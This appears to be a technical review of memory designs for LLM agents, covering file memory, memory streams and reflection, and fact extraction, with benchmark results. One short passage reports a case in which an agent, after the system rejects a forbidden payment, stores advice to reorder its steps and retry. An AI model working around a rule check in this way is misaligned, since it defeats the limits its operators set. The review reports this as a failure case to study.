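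Each subfolder has an index file, and an index at the top of the main folder lists the subfolders. The agent uses the file and folder names to find the right file, much as MemGPT uses its summary as a clue. It has no embedding search by default, but developers can add one. When the user moves to Porto, the agent edits a line in the file about her and commits the change to git. The history keeps the old line, so a developer can see when the agent changed her city and restore the earlier version if the change was a mistake.

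Letta acknowledges that memory files accumulate redundant content and lose structure over long use. Its software can start a second agent that makes a backup, splits long files and merges duplicates, aiming for 15 to 25 focused files. Other background agents review recent conversations and add to the memory. Each works on its own copy of the folder, and git merges the results. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), which compares 12 memory systems, finds that local repairs are more cost-efficient than complete reorganisations.

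### File memory from other developers

Several other companies now offer developers file-based memory for the agents they build, separately from the memory features in consumer chatbots. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude six commands for a folder of files: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. Claude requests an operation, and the developer's program carries it out on storage the developer controls. The program can also refuse or filter requests.

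Anthropic automatically adds an instruction for Claude to view the memory folder before doing anything else. The instruction also tells Claude to assume that its context window might be reset at any moment, so that it saves progress as it works. MemGPT, by contrast, warns the model when the window is nearly full. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that Claude create a progress log and a list of features in the first session, then read both at the start of each later session and update the log before the session ends. Developers can combine the memory tool with compaction, using the files to keep information that must not be lost.

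The replace command returns an error if the old text occurs more than once in a file, so Claude can't change the wrong line by accident. But the command checks only one file. If Claude had recorded "Lives in Lisbon" in two files, it could correct one and leave the other out of date.

In April 2026, OpenAI updated its toolkit for building agents so that the agents can work with files and run commands (OpenAI, *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, 2026). The toolkit's memory feature puts a summary in the prompt, and the agent can search the memory files when the summary isn't enough. This is similar to MemGPT, which also combines a summary with a searchable store. OpenHands, a coding agent, works more simply. According to its *Persistent Memory* documentation, it keeps notes in Markdown files that load into the prompt at the start of each conversation. Users have to switch the feature on.

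Many coding agents also read instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers set rules for a project. *Memorix* (2026) explains that the program loads these files in full before the agent starts, while ordinary files enter the prompt only when the agent opens them. An instruction never to call the production database is therefore safer in AGENTS.md than in a note the agent has to find, though it then takes up space in every prompt.

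### Does keeping the files in order pay?

These products rely on agents to keep a growing collection of files in order, and assume that the order is worth having. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), published in July, tested both assumptions. The study gave agents three roles around a shared folder:

- **A management agent** sorts new material into files and reorganises them.
- **A search agent** answers questions from the files and cites its sources.
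- **An execution agent** carries out tasks, and the system turns the records of its attempts into skill files, which are reusable instructions for similar tasks.

Each file begins with a short description so the search agent can judge it without reading the rest. Each file also links its facts to their sources.

The researchers ran the system on long-conversation benchmarks and on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. They compared three ways of storing the same material: folders organised by an agent, a verbatim dump, and a store that retrieves the material in chunks. They also varied the amount of material, the strength of the models in each role and the tools, giving some agents a full command line and others a few functions similar to Anthropic's. As the memory grew, they tracked the quality of the answers, the cost and the condition of the files.

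Organised folders roughly halved the resources needed for retrieval when there was a lot of material, but no agent in the study answered better because of them. No single way of arranging the store gave the best answers everywhere. As the folders grew, only the strongest management agent kept them in order. Changing the tools affected the store's structure as much as changing the model did, so a developer whose agent keeps untidy notes could try different tools before paying for a stronger model.

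On the embodied tasks, a verbatim log of past attempts worked best for a strong execution agent. With a weak agent the result reversed, and only the best set of skill files still worked well. More accumulated memory helped every model the researchers tested, and early memories remained useful, so a memory folder can still help as it becomes disorganized.

Halving the retrieval cost is a substantial saving, because agents spend much of their effort looking for files. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) finds that searching takes about 43% of an agent's turns and 28% of its cost, averaged over several benchmarks. But organising a folder has its own cost, *B*. If answering a question from the unorganised folder costs *c*, halving that saves *c*/2 per question, and the agent recovers the cost of organising after 2*B*/*c* questions. An agent that consults its memory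 constantly will recover that cost much sooner than one that consults it once a week.

Subfolders save effort only if their names and summaries let the agent skip more searching than the extra levels add. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* also arranged one document collection in four ways, with the files either in a single folder or in a tree ten levels deep, and with either descriptive or random names. Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents, averaged 3 to 6 search turns per run in the single folder with descriptive names and 7 to 16 in the tree with random names. Deeper trees added searches, probably because the agent has to list the contents of each level.

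Some of the disorder may come from models not trying to organise their memory. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), hints about how to arrange the memory improved agents' results by more than the difference between the two memory systems compared, but many errors remained. Another remedy is to leave less to the model. In SOMEM, the system in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), the model groups and revises its Markdown notes, while the surrounding program preserves the source evidence and keeps the structure consistent.

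Training a model for the job looks more promising. Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Librarian Agents*, trained a model to prepare a folder of documents before it knew what questions would come. This builder can write summary files with links to their sources, merge them, delete them or stop, but it can't delete the original documents. Every eight steps, a second model that doesn't change during training answers questions from the folder. If *S*(*F*) is the share of questions it answers correctly from folder *F*, the builder's reward at step *t* is

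*S*(*F*ₜ) − *S*(*F*ₜ₋₈)

with a further reward for correct answers from the finished folder. On 50 held-out tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of web research questions with a fixed set of documents, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 33 percentage points. On BRIGHT, a benchmark that the builder had not trained on, the average gain was 31 points.

A further test suggests that these gains don't contradict the July study. When Singh and colleagues put all the builder's files in one folder, accuracy held steady, but the answering model used 5,497 tokens on navigation, up from 3,635. The better answers therefore came from what the builder wrote in the files, and the folder hierarchy only reduced the tokens needed to find it. Both benchmarks use fixed document collections, so they don't test whether a trained builder could keep its files in order through months of new and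 conflicting information.

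## Memory streams and reflection

In a memory stream, the program records everything the agent observes and uses a formula to choose which records go back into the prompt. MemGPT and the file-based agents that followed it instead rely on the model to save what matters and search for it later. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) introduced the first well-known memory stream, using it to run 25 characters in a simulated village called Smallville. The paper also introduced reflection, in which the model periodically draws conclusions from the records and the program stores those conclusions as further memories.

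### How the stream selects a memory

Each entry in the stream is a plain sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", with the time the program created it and the time it last retrieved it. When a character has to act or answer a question, the program scores every entry on three measures:

- **Recency** is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry.
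- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program creates the entry. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the entry and the embedding of the current query, which is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions.

The program rescales each measure so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them up:

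score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt until the context window is full.

Suppose the travel assistant has three entries. Two days after reporting her move to Porto, the user asks which city she lives in. The assistant last retrieved the Lisbon entry 200 hours ago and the rule about flights 100 hours ago. The importance and relevance values below are invented for illustration, and each arrow shows the rescaling.

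| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The user lives in Lisbon" | 0.37 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.00 |
| "Never book the user on a morning flight" | 0.61 → 0.57 | 8 → 1 | 0.30 → 0 | 1.57 |
| "The user has moved to Porto" | 0.79 → 1 | 6 → 0.33 | 0.78 → 0.96 | 2.29 |

The Porto entry ranks first. The Lisbon entry matches the question slightly better but is less recent and less important. It ranks below even the rule about flights, which has nothing to do with the question, because with equal weights an entry's other scores can make up for low relevance.

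The ranking changes if the assistant retrieved the Lisbon entry an hour earlier. That entry then has the highest recency and scores 2.00, against 1.76 for Porto. An outdated fact that the agent keeps retrieving therefore stays near the top.

The decay rate also suits a two-day simulation better than an assistant that someone uses for months. Recency halves about every six days and falls to 3% after a month. By October, entries last retrieved in March and June would both have a recency close to zero compared with entries from that week, so the recency score would barely favor the later city. A developer would need a slower decay or a separate rule for replacing outdated facts.

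### How the agent reflects

Park and colleagues added reflection because agents that had only observations generalised poorly. When the researchers asked a character named Klaus Mueller whom he would spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but barely knew. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The program adds up the importance scores of recent observations and starts a round of reflection when the total exceeds 150. In Smallville, this happened two or three times a day. Each round has four steps:

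1. The model reads the 100 most recent entries and proposes three high-level questions that they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about.
2. The program uses each question as a search query and retrieves the relevant entries, which can include earlier reflections.
3. The model writes five insights and cites the entries that support each one. For example, it concluded that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification because of entries 1, 2, 8 and 15.
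4. The program stores each insight in the stream, with pointers to the entries that the model cited.

Since a reflection can cite other reflections, the entries form trees, with observations at the bottom and more abstract conclusions towards the top. If the travel assistant's user refuses a 7 a.m. flight and twice requests a late check-out, the model might infer that she sleeps late. In a later round, it could combine this with a reflection that she enjoys museums and infer that she would like to visit them in the afternoon.

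### Testing whether the characters were believable

After two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, plans and likely reactions to events, and their deeper understanding of other people. Each of 100 participants watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. Four sets came from the agent, with different types of memory available to it, and a crowd worker who had studied the same replay wrote the fifth. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings using TrueSkill, a system developed for ranking video-game players.

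| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Agent with observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Agent with observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowd worker | 22.95 |
| Agent with no memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences between pairs were statistically significant except the one between the crowd workers and the agent with no memory. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the full agent's 3-point lead over the agent without reflections means participants would prefer the full agent's answer about 69% of the time.

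The researchers removed memories only for the interviews. Every agent had run with the full design for both days, so its earlier conclusions had already influenced its remaining observations and plans. Park and colleagues therefore think the test underestimates the effect. On the other hand, they wrote a fifth of the questions to require deeper inference, such as one asking Maria what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, but with them she suggested books or software for composing music mathematically.

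Believability also differs from accurate recall. Isabella correctly remembered that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Another character said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. Participants could look through the agent's memories, but they ranked the answers by believability and had no answer key. The experiment is good evidence that reflections make a simulated character more convincing, but it doesn't show that an assistant with reflections would answer more questions correctly.

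### Reflections, summaries and extracted facts

A summary of the travel assistant's records might record that the user discussed flights and asked for late check-outs. A system that extracts facts, such as Mem0, might store "No morning flights". Both restate what she said in fewer words. The reflection that she sleeps late adds something she never said. It could help the assistant plan her day, but it could be wrong. She might avoid morning flights because she takes her children to school.

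Researchers use "reflection" more loosely. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as evaluating a past sequence of actions and storing a refined version, which includes corrected and condensed records as well as new conclusions. The "reflect" operation in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) both answers questions and updates stored beliefs. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) lists reflection as part of retrieval in the SimpleMem system. A published gain from "reflection" may therefore come from something other than stored conclusions.

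### Mastra's running log of observations

Some newer systems keep a condensed log in the prompt at all times instead of ranking memories for each question. *Observational Memory* (Barnes, 2026) describes Mastra's system, in which two background agents maintain the log.

The Observer runs when recent messages pass a token limit. It turns them into short, dated notes, which replace the messages in the prompt. Each note has a priority and up to three dates: when the Observer wrote it, the date it refers to, and how far off that date is. The Reflector runs when the log of notes passes a limit, 40,000 tokens by default, according to Mastra's *Announcing Observational Memory*. It rewrites the log, combining related notes, looking for patterns and removing notes that later ones have replaced. When the travel assistant's user moves to Porto, the Observer adds a dated note, and the Lisbon note can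 remain until the Reflector removes it.

The main agent reads the whole log, so it doesn't depend on a search to find the right note. Between turns, the log usually changes only by additions at the end, so the provider can reuse cached input. In Mastra's LongMemEval-S runs, the prompt averaged about 30,000 tokens, which costs 30 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price, or 3 cents if all of it is cached. Only a run of the Reflector invalidates the entire cache. However, the agent can't see any detail that the Observer left out, and VentureBeat considers the design less suitable for compliance work that relies heavily on recall.

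Barnes reports these LongMemEval-S scores with GPT-4o as the reader. GPT-4o also judged Mastra's runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the log.

| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| The full history | 60.20% |
| The 20 best matches from Mastra's ordinary retrieval | 80.05% |
| Only the sessions containing the evidence | 82.4% |
| The observation log | 84.23% |

The last figure is an average over six question categories. Counted by question, GPT-4o answered 424 of 500 correctly, or 84.8%. The log scored 24 points higher than the full history, but ordinary retrieval also scored 20 points higher. Barnes emphasises that the log also beat the evidence sessions, but acknowledges that such a small gap could be due to variation between runs. Wu and colleagues got 87.0% from GPT-4o with those sessions, so the comparison depends on how the sessions are presented to the model. With GPT-5 mini as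 the reader model, the log scored 94.87%, but Barnes gives no full-context baseline for that model.

These results are probably a weak test of the Reflector. The Observer shortened the histories about sixfold, to roughly 19,000 tokens. If Mastra used its default limit of 40,000 tokens, the Reflector would rarely have run.

### What stored conclusions add to benchmark scores

*Pre-Storage Reasoning for Episodic Memory* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct test. Its system, PREMem, first extracts dated statements from each session and groups similar ones. When a new group resembles one from an earlier session, a model compares the two and writes down what it infers, such as a changed preference or a link between someone's language lessons and travel plans. PREMem stores these inferences with the extracted statements and searches both when a question arrives.

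The researchers then removed the inferences and kept the extracted statements. An LLM judge scored the answers on LongMemEval-S and on all 1,986 LoCoMo questions.

| Reader | LongMemEval-S, with inferences | Without | LoCoMo, with inferences | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.7 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.5 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.7 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 47.3 |
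| Gemma 3 27B | 61.9 | 59.9 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.6 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 64.7 |

On LoCoMo, the inferences raised every reader's score, by an average of 2.9 points. On LongMemEval-S, they raised scores for three readers and lowered them for three, for an average gain of 0.2 points. The LongMemEval-S results don't support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning before storage significantly improves performance across all model sizes. Removing the extraction step had a much larger effect, lowering scores by an average of 35 points on LongMemEval-S and 22 on LoCoMo.

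*HeLa-Mem* (2026) reports a larger effect. With GPT-4o mini, removing the system's "reflective agent" reduced its LoCoMo score from 34.74% to 29.87%, and the drop was largest on questions that combine several turns. This result is for one model and comes from removing a whole component.

One reason for the small gains is that most questions in these benchmarks are about what the speakers said. *Rethinking Memory as Continuously Evolving Connectivity* (2026) observes that LoCoMo depends more on accurate recall than on complex reasoning. Results from *RecMem* (2026) fit this explanation. With GPT-4.1 mini and an LLM judge, removing its event summaries lowered the LoCoMo score from 81.10 to 79.94, while removing its detailed facts lowered it to 70.58.

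Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, made the same criticism of both benchmarks and wrote 26,449 questions that require inferences from scattered remarks and images. One type covers patterns of behaviour, such as a speaker's habit of shifting blame. GPT-4o judged the free-form answers, and six text-memory systems running on GPT-4o mini scored between 19.0% and 23.2% on them. The researchers' own method scored 32.9% with a smaller model, which they trained on a fifth of the benchmark. That model infers its answer from retrieved dialogue when it receives the question, so answering such questions well doesn't require a stored reflection.

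Reflections seem to help more when an agent attempts similar tasks repeatedly. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compared agents trained to use different records of their earlier attempts. On the puzzle game Sokoban, agents that kept only reflections scored 56.4, against 34.8 for agents that kept only the raw record. The gap was 11 points on Minesweeper and 3.5 on a shopping task. Agents that kept both did slightly worse than those that kept only reflections, perhaps because the reflections were more concise and focused.

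### When a stored conclusion is wrong

Suppose the travel assistant's user makes three trips from Porto to Lisbon for dental treatment, and the model concludes that she is moving back to Lisbon. The program stores this conclusion as an ordinary sentence. When the assistant later needs her departure city, it may retrieve the sentence and book from the wrong airport. Each retrieval also makes the entry count as recent again, and the model can cite it as evidence in later reflections.

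The citations let a developer trace the mistake to the three trips, but they wouldn't have prevented it, because the trips did happen. Du recommends requiring these citations but notes that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative. Du is most concerned about conclusions that stop an agent from gathering further evidence. For example, an agent that decides a request to a service always fails will stop making it, so it will never discover that the request works.

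A model may follow a false memory even when it can work out the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. On a maths problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent recognised that the answer was 61 but doubled it to 122.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied this kind of failure in logs from Reflexion. In this 2023 design, an agent that fails a task writes a diagnosis and reads it before the next attempt. The agent in the logs ran on GPT-3.5 and did household tasks in a text simulation. It wrote reflections on 50 tasks. On 16 of them, at least half of the later reflections nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections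 were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the program restated the task before every attempt.

When the researchers erased the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. With its reflections, it had needed seven and eight attempts to solve those two. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad memories were not the only obstacle. Dixit and colleagues argue that the reflections made those 14 tasks harder too, but their evidence is unclear, since they say in one place that the agent originally solved them after an average of 7.6 attempts and in another that it did not solve them within ten. When they repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, every reflection named the right object, so newer models may name the wrong one less often. The agent still solved only the same two tasks.

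Better feedback helps the model reflect. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that gives the model a list of the actions that had no effect before it reflects. With GPT-3.5, 86% of reflections then named the right object, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks.

Another remedy is to have other models check a lesson before the program stores it. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model reviewing its own work may rationalise an early error instead of correcting it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a case where the rules forbid paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. After the system rejects such a payment, the agent attributes the rejection to the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The paper proposes having a separate model write the lesson and storing it only if all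 the reviewers agree.

Developers can also switch off the memory of past reflections. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this can help when early reflections are wrong, though keeping the memory on gave better results in most of its tests. A travel assistant can more simply ask the user whether she is moving back to Lisbon before it stores that conclusion.

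## Extracted facts or the original words

In extraction, a model picks out the facts in a conversation and writes each one as a short statement, which the agent later reads instead of the conversation. Unlike reflection, extraction should only restate what the speakers said. Mem0, Zep and A-Mem all use some version of extraction. They differ most in how they handle outdated facts and the user's own words.

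### Mem0: a list of facts that a model edits

Chhikara and colleagues describe a process that runs on every new pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. A model reads the pair, a summary of the whole conversation and the ten messages before it, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the program then finds the ten most similar stored facts, and the model chooses one of four operations:

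- **ADD** stores the new fact if the store has no equivalent.
- **UPDATE** adds detail to an existing fact.
- **DELETE** removes a fact that the new one contradicts.
- **NOOP** changes nothing.

When the travel assistant's user gives her city and her rule about flights in March, the model might write "Lives in Lisbon" and "Prefers afternoon flights". After her message in June, the store should contain "Lives in Porto" and no longer mention Lisbon. The assistant then has no conflicting facts to choose between, but it can't say where she lived in April. If the model mistook a week's visit to Porto for a move, it would delete a correct fact. A second version of Mem0, which stores facts as a graph, marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of removing them.

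### Zep: a graph of dated facts

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first stores each message unchanged, as an "episode". A model then reads the message along with the four before it and extracts entities, such as people and places, and facts that connect them. For example, "The user lives in Lisbon" becomes a LIVES_IN link between the user and Lisbon.

Zep can store four timestamps with each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it and when Zep marked it as out of date. A model compares each new fact with related ones, and if two contradict each other, Zep sets the old fact's end time to the new one's start time. After June, the graph would show the user living in Lisbon from March to June and in Porto from June onwards, so the assistant could answer questions about either period. The March date would only be approximate,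 because Zep's prompt dates a present-tense fact from the message that states it, and she may have already lived in Lisbon for years by then.

Every fact links back to its episode, so a developer can check it against what the user wrote. Zep's *Context Graph overview* says the link doesn't guarantee that the fact is correct. The search that Rasmussen and colleagues describe returns facts and summaries, not episodes, so the agent would normally work from the extracted wording.

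### A-Mem: notes that change as others arrive

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) based *A-MEM* on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked index cards. Each note contains the original message and its time, plus keywords, tags and a description that a model writes. The program computes one embedding from all of this text. When a new note arrives, the program finds the most similar existing notes, and the model decides which to link to it and whether to rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls per memory, one to write the note and one for the links and rewriting.

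In June, A-Mem might link the note about Porto to the March note and change the March note's description from "home city and flight rule" to "former home city and flight rule". The March note still contains the original message, including the word "never".

Xu and colleagues tested the links and the rewriting on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini. On one category of questions, notes alone had an F1 score of 24.55. Adding links raised it to 31.24, and adding rewriting as well raised it to 45.85. Xu and colleagues label these questions multi-hop, but Chhikara and colleagues list the 45.85 under temporal questions. None of the three versions searched the original messages, so the test doesn't show whether notes work better than the messages themselves.

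| System | What it might hold about her city | What it might hold about flights | Her own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | "Lives in Porto" | "Prefers afternoon flights" | Not among the memories it searches |
| Zep | Lisbon, March to June; Porto, from June | A link from the user to "afternoon flights" | Kept as episodes, which its search doesn't return |
| A-Mem | Two linked notes, the older one marked as out of date | A note with a description of the rule | Kept in each note |

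### How "never" becomes "prefers"

A city is easy to extract as a fact because it is a single value that a later value replaces. The rule about flights is harder to extract because shortening it to "Prefers afternoon flights" loses the word "never".

An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, gives a similar example from programming. A user writes "Please use type hints everywhere", and a summary records that the user prefers a consistent code style with type hints. To test this effect, An planted such facts and instructions early in artificial 50-turn conversations, then asked GPT-4o mini about them. Its answers contained the exact wording 14.0% of the time when it read rolling summaries and 91.0% when it read the original text. An extraction system that saved an exact quote with each fact reached 93.0%, so extraction doesn't have to soften an instruction. On ordinary conversations, however,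 An found that the same extractor sometimes missed negative preferences or reversed them.

A store's format can also hide the difference between a rule and a preference. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), which presents a rival system, criticizes Zep's graph for using the same kind of link for scheduling details and identity traits. A strict rule would get the same kind of link too, so the assistant could judge how strict it is only from its wording.

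*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports a test of Graphiti, Zep's open-source engine, on 385 difficult cases meant to probe exact wording. With DeepSeek-V3.1 building the graph, Graphiti passed one of the 40 cases that involved compound facts. It did best on cases about time, where its validity dates help, but passed only 24% of them. Stores that kept the raw text scored between 82% and 100% in most categories. The test used only Graphiti's rewritten facts and not its episodes, so the results don't measure Zep's full design.

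### Why developers extract facts

Chhikara and colleagues credit Mem0's results to "capturing only the most salient facts in memory" instead of retrieving large pieces of conversation. In their example, a user mentions being vegetarian, spends hours discussing code and then asks about dinner. The full conversation contains thousands of tokens irrelevant to that question, which a short list of facts leaves out. On LoCoMo, Mem0 put an average of 1,764 tokens of memories in the prompt, while the full conversation took about 26,000 by their count. Mem0 gave 95% of its answers within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when the prompt contained the full conversation. Rasmussen and colleagues emphasise updates, because ordinary document search assumes a collection that rarely changes.

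Most of these savings come from selecting a small part of the history, and searching the original text does that too. The case for extraction therefore depends on whether extracted facts give better answers than passages of similar length. Chhikara and colleagues compared the two on LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions, with an LLM judging the answers. Mem0 scored 66.9% and the best passage search scored 61.0%.

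But they never retrieved more than two passages. The best result came from two passages of 256 tokens, which gave the reader about 500 tokens of conversation, less than a third of what Mem0 supplied. They say they stopped at two because a third passage would have covered the whole conversation. That is roughly true of their largest passages, which were 8,192 tokens each, but even ten passages of 256 tokens would have covered only a tenth of the conversation.

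### A test that changes only what is stored

A more careful comparison by An tested two versions of CogCanvas, a memory system that extracts facts. In one version, GPT-4o mini read 40 turns at a time and wrote short records of eight types, such as decisions, events and personal attributes, each with a supporting quote. The other version skipped extraction and cut the transcript into overlapping chunks of 512 characters, each marked with the session date. The rest of the pipeline was the same. It searched the store and reranked the results, GPT-4o answered from the top 15 items, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The LoCoMo test used the 699 questions in the multi-hop, temporal and open-domain categories.

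| What GPT-4o read from | LoCoMo, 699 questions | LongMemEval-S, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Chunks and extracted facts together | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| Extracted facts | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| The whole history | 59.9% | 60.6% |

(The 60.6% comes from LongMemEval's authors, who used GPT-4o as the judge.)

Chunks scored higher on every type of answerable question in both benchmarks. The lead was smallest on LongMemEval's 72 questions about changed facts, where chunks scored 77.8% and extracted facts scored 69.4%. That difference could be due to chance. An left LoCoMo's 841 single-hop questions out of the main comparison, which is partly why the scores there look low. On the single-hop questions, chunks scored 82.6% and extracted facts scored 49.3%.

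An also tested other explanations for the gap. Facts are shorter than chunks, so 15 of them give the reader less text, but raising the number to 60 brought the LoCoMo score only to 29.2%. On three conversations, extracting facts with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini made no significant difference. With Claude models as both extractor and reader, chunks scored 53.9% and facts 33.2%. All seven judges, from five companies, scored the answers from chunks higher, by 13 to 17 points on LoCoMo.

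Some of the gap comes from the length of the stored items, because a longer passage gives each sentence more context. An cut the original transcript into pieces about as short as the extracted facts and gave the reader the same total amount of text as with the longer chunks. The score fell by 6.6 points, compared with a gap of 16.3 points between chunks and facts in the same set of runs.

The size of the gap also depends on the rest of the pipeline. In a simpler set-up with GPT-4o mini as the reader and no reranking model, chunks led the same kind of extracted facts by only 4.6 points. Chunks scored higher in every version of the LoCoMo test, but the 16-point lead may not hold elsewhere.

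Keeping the original wording did not guarantee a good score either. An also tested a basic search over chunks of the same size but without session dates, and gave the reader ten of them. It scored 27.6% on the 699 LoCoMo questions, about the same as extracted facts. On temporal questions it scored 14.0%, against 50.2% for the dated chunks. If a user says "I moved yesterday", the agent needs the date of the message to work out when the user moved.

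CogCanvas might be a poor extraction system, so An also ran Mem0's official package on the 1,540 questions that most papers use. GPT-4o extracted the facts and answered the questions, and GPT-4o mini again judged the answers. Mem0 scored 54.7%, dated chunks 69.9% and the full conversation 74.4%. Mem0 nearly matched the chunks on multi-hop questions (44.3% against 46.5%) but scored much lower on temporal questions (19.3% against 59.2%). Chhikara and colleagues had reported the opposite order, with extracted facts scoring higher than passages.

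An also rebuilt A-Mem's mechanism inside the fixed pipeline, where it scored about 22 points below chunks. Lost wording is a less convincing explanation for this gap, because each note in Xu and colleagues' A-Mem design keeps the original message.

### Does losing words cause the errors?

An then randomly deleted a share of the tokens in every chunk and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. As the share of tokens kept fell in four steps from 100% to 20%, accuracy on the 699 LoCoMo questions fell from 43.9% to 35.5%, 23.9%, 14.6% and 9.0%.

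An extractor is meant to delete the words that matter least, so random deletion exaggerates the harm. An therefore repeated the test using a compression model from the SeCom system to choose what to remove. Removing a quarter of the text lowered the score only from 47.4% to 46.9%, but removing half lowered it to 36.9%. A model can safely drop some of a conversation before the future questions are known, but it can't drop much more without losing answers.

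An looked at LoCoMo questions that the system answered correctly from chunks but wrongly from facts, even when it could read 60 facts. For 58 of these questions, the answer appeared word for word in a single turn of the conversation. Of those 58 answers, 17 were missing from every extracted record and 23 survived only in raw text that the extractor had copied as context. In the remaining 18 cases, the search or the reader had failed. For example, the conversation implies that a speaker named Caroline is single, but the extractor never recorded this as a fact. Casual dates and emotions also tended to be lost.

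### What extraction saves

At OpenAI's prices in May 2026, answering the 699 LoCoMo questions with GPT-4o cost $2.33 from extracted facts, including extraction, and $3.84 from chunks. But the system that read facts answered fewer questions correctly, so the cost of 1,000 correct answers was nearly the same, at $11.90 from facts and $12.50 from chunks. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, the same run would cost more from facts ($0.27) than from chunks ($0.23), because extraction would make up about half the cost of using facts.

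These figures favour extraction because the benchmark asks about 70 questions per conversation, which spreads the cost of extraction over many answers. They also leave out the cost of wrong answers, such as a travel assistant booking the wrong flight, which can far exceed the fraction of a cent saved on the prompt.

More elaborate stores take much longer to build. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that the open-source version of Zep needed several hours to process LoCoMo and had not finished LongMemEval after two days. Each new message takes more work as Zep's graph grows, because there are more entities and facts to compare it with. Zep's commercial service has changed since that version, so its build times may be shorter.

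Keeping facts alongside the original chunks lowered accuracy slightly on both benchmarks, but neither drop was statistically significant. A developer who wants facts for another purpose, such as showing users what the assistant has stored about them, can therefore keep the facts with the original text.

### Where extraction does better

Extraction beat chunk retrieval in one of An's tests. An wrote artificial conversations with a few planted facts, each stated in a single message and matching one of the extractor's types. The questions required combining two or three of these facts, for example to explain why someone had made a decision. Answers passed if they contained at least 80% of a set of keywords, with no LLM judge. GPT-4o mini passed 81.0% of the questions using extracted facts, 55.5% using a basic chunk search and about 25% using the main chunk pipeline. Because the two searches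 over the same chunks scored so differently, An draws no conclusion from this test about which retrieval design is better. The result still suggests that extraction suits information that arrives as separate, clearly stated items, such as the decisions in a project log.

Extracted facts are likely to help with questions that span several sessions, since short statements from many sessions fit in one prompt. Wu and colleagues, who built LongMemEval, found that replacing conversations with extracted facts improved answers to these questions but lowered accuracy overall. Rasmussen and colleagues also found a gain on multi-session questions when they tested Zep on LongMemEval-S. With GPT-4o as reader and judge, accuracy on these questions rose from 44.3% with the full history to 57.9% with Zep, while accuracy on questions about something the assistant had said fell from 94.6% to 80.4%.

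Zep's gain is measured against a baseline that uses the full history, though, and searching the original text could also beat that baseline. An compared the two kinds of store directly on this type of question, and chunks of original text scored 62.8%, while extracted facts scored 34.7%. Whether facts help across sessions seems to depend on how a system extracts them.

The clearest weakness of chunks is abstention. On LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, GPT-4o correctly declined to answer 6.5% of the time with chunks and 15.0% with extracted facts. Both rates are very poor. Facts do better because a store of facts holds less, so the model is less likely to find something to guess from. On LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions, the two stores differed by only one question.

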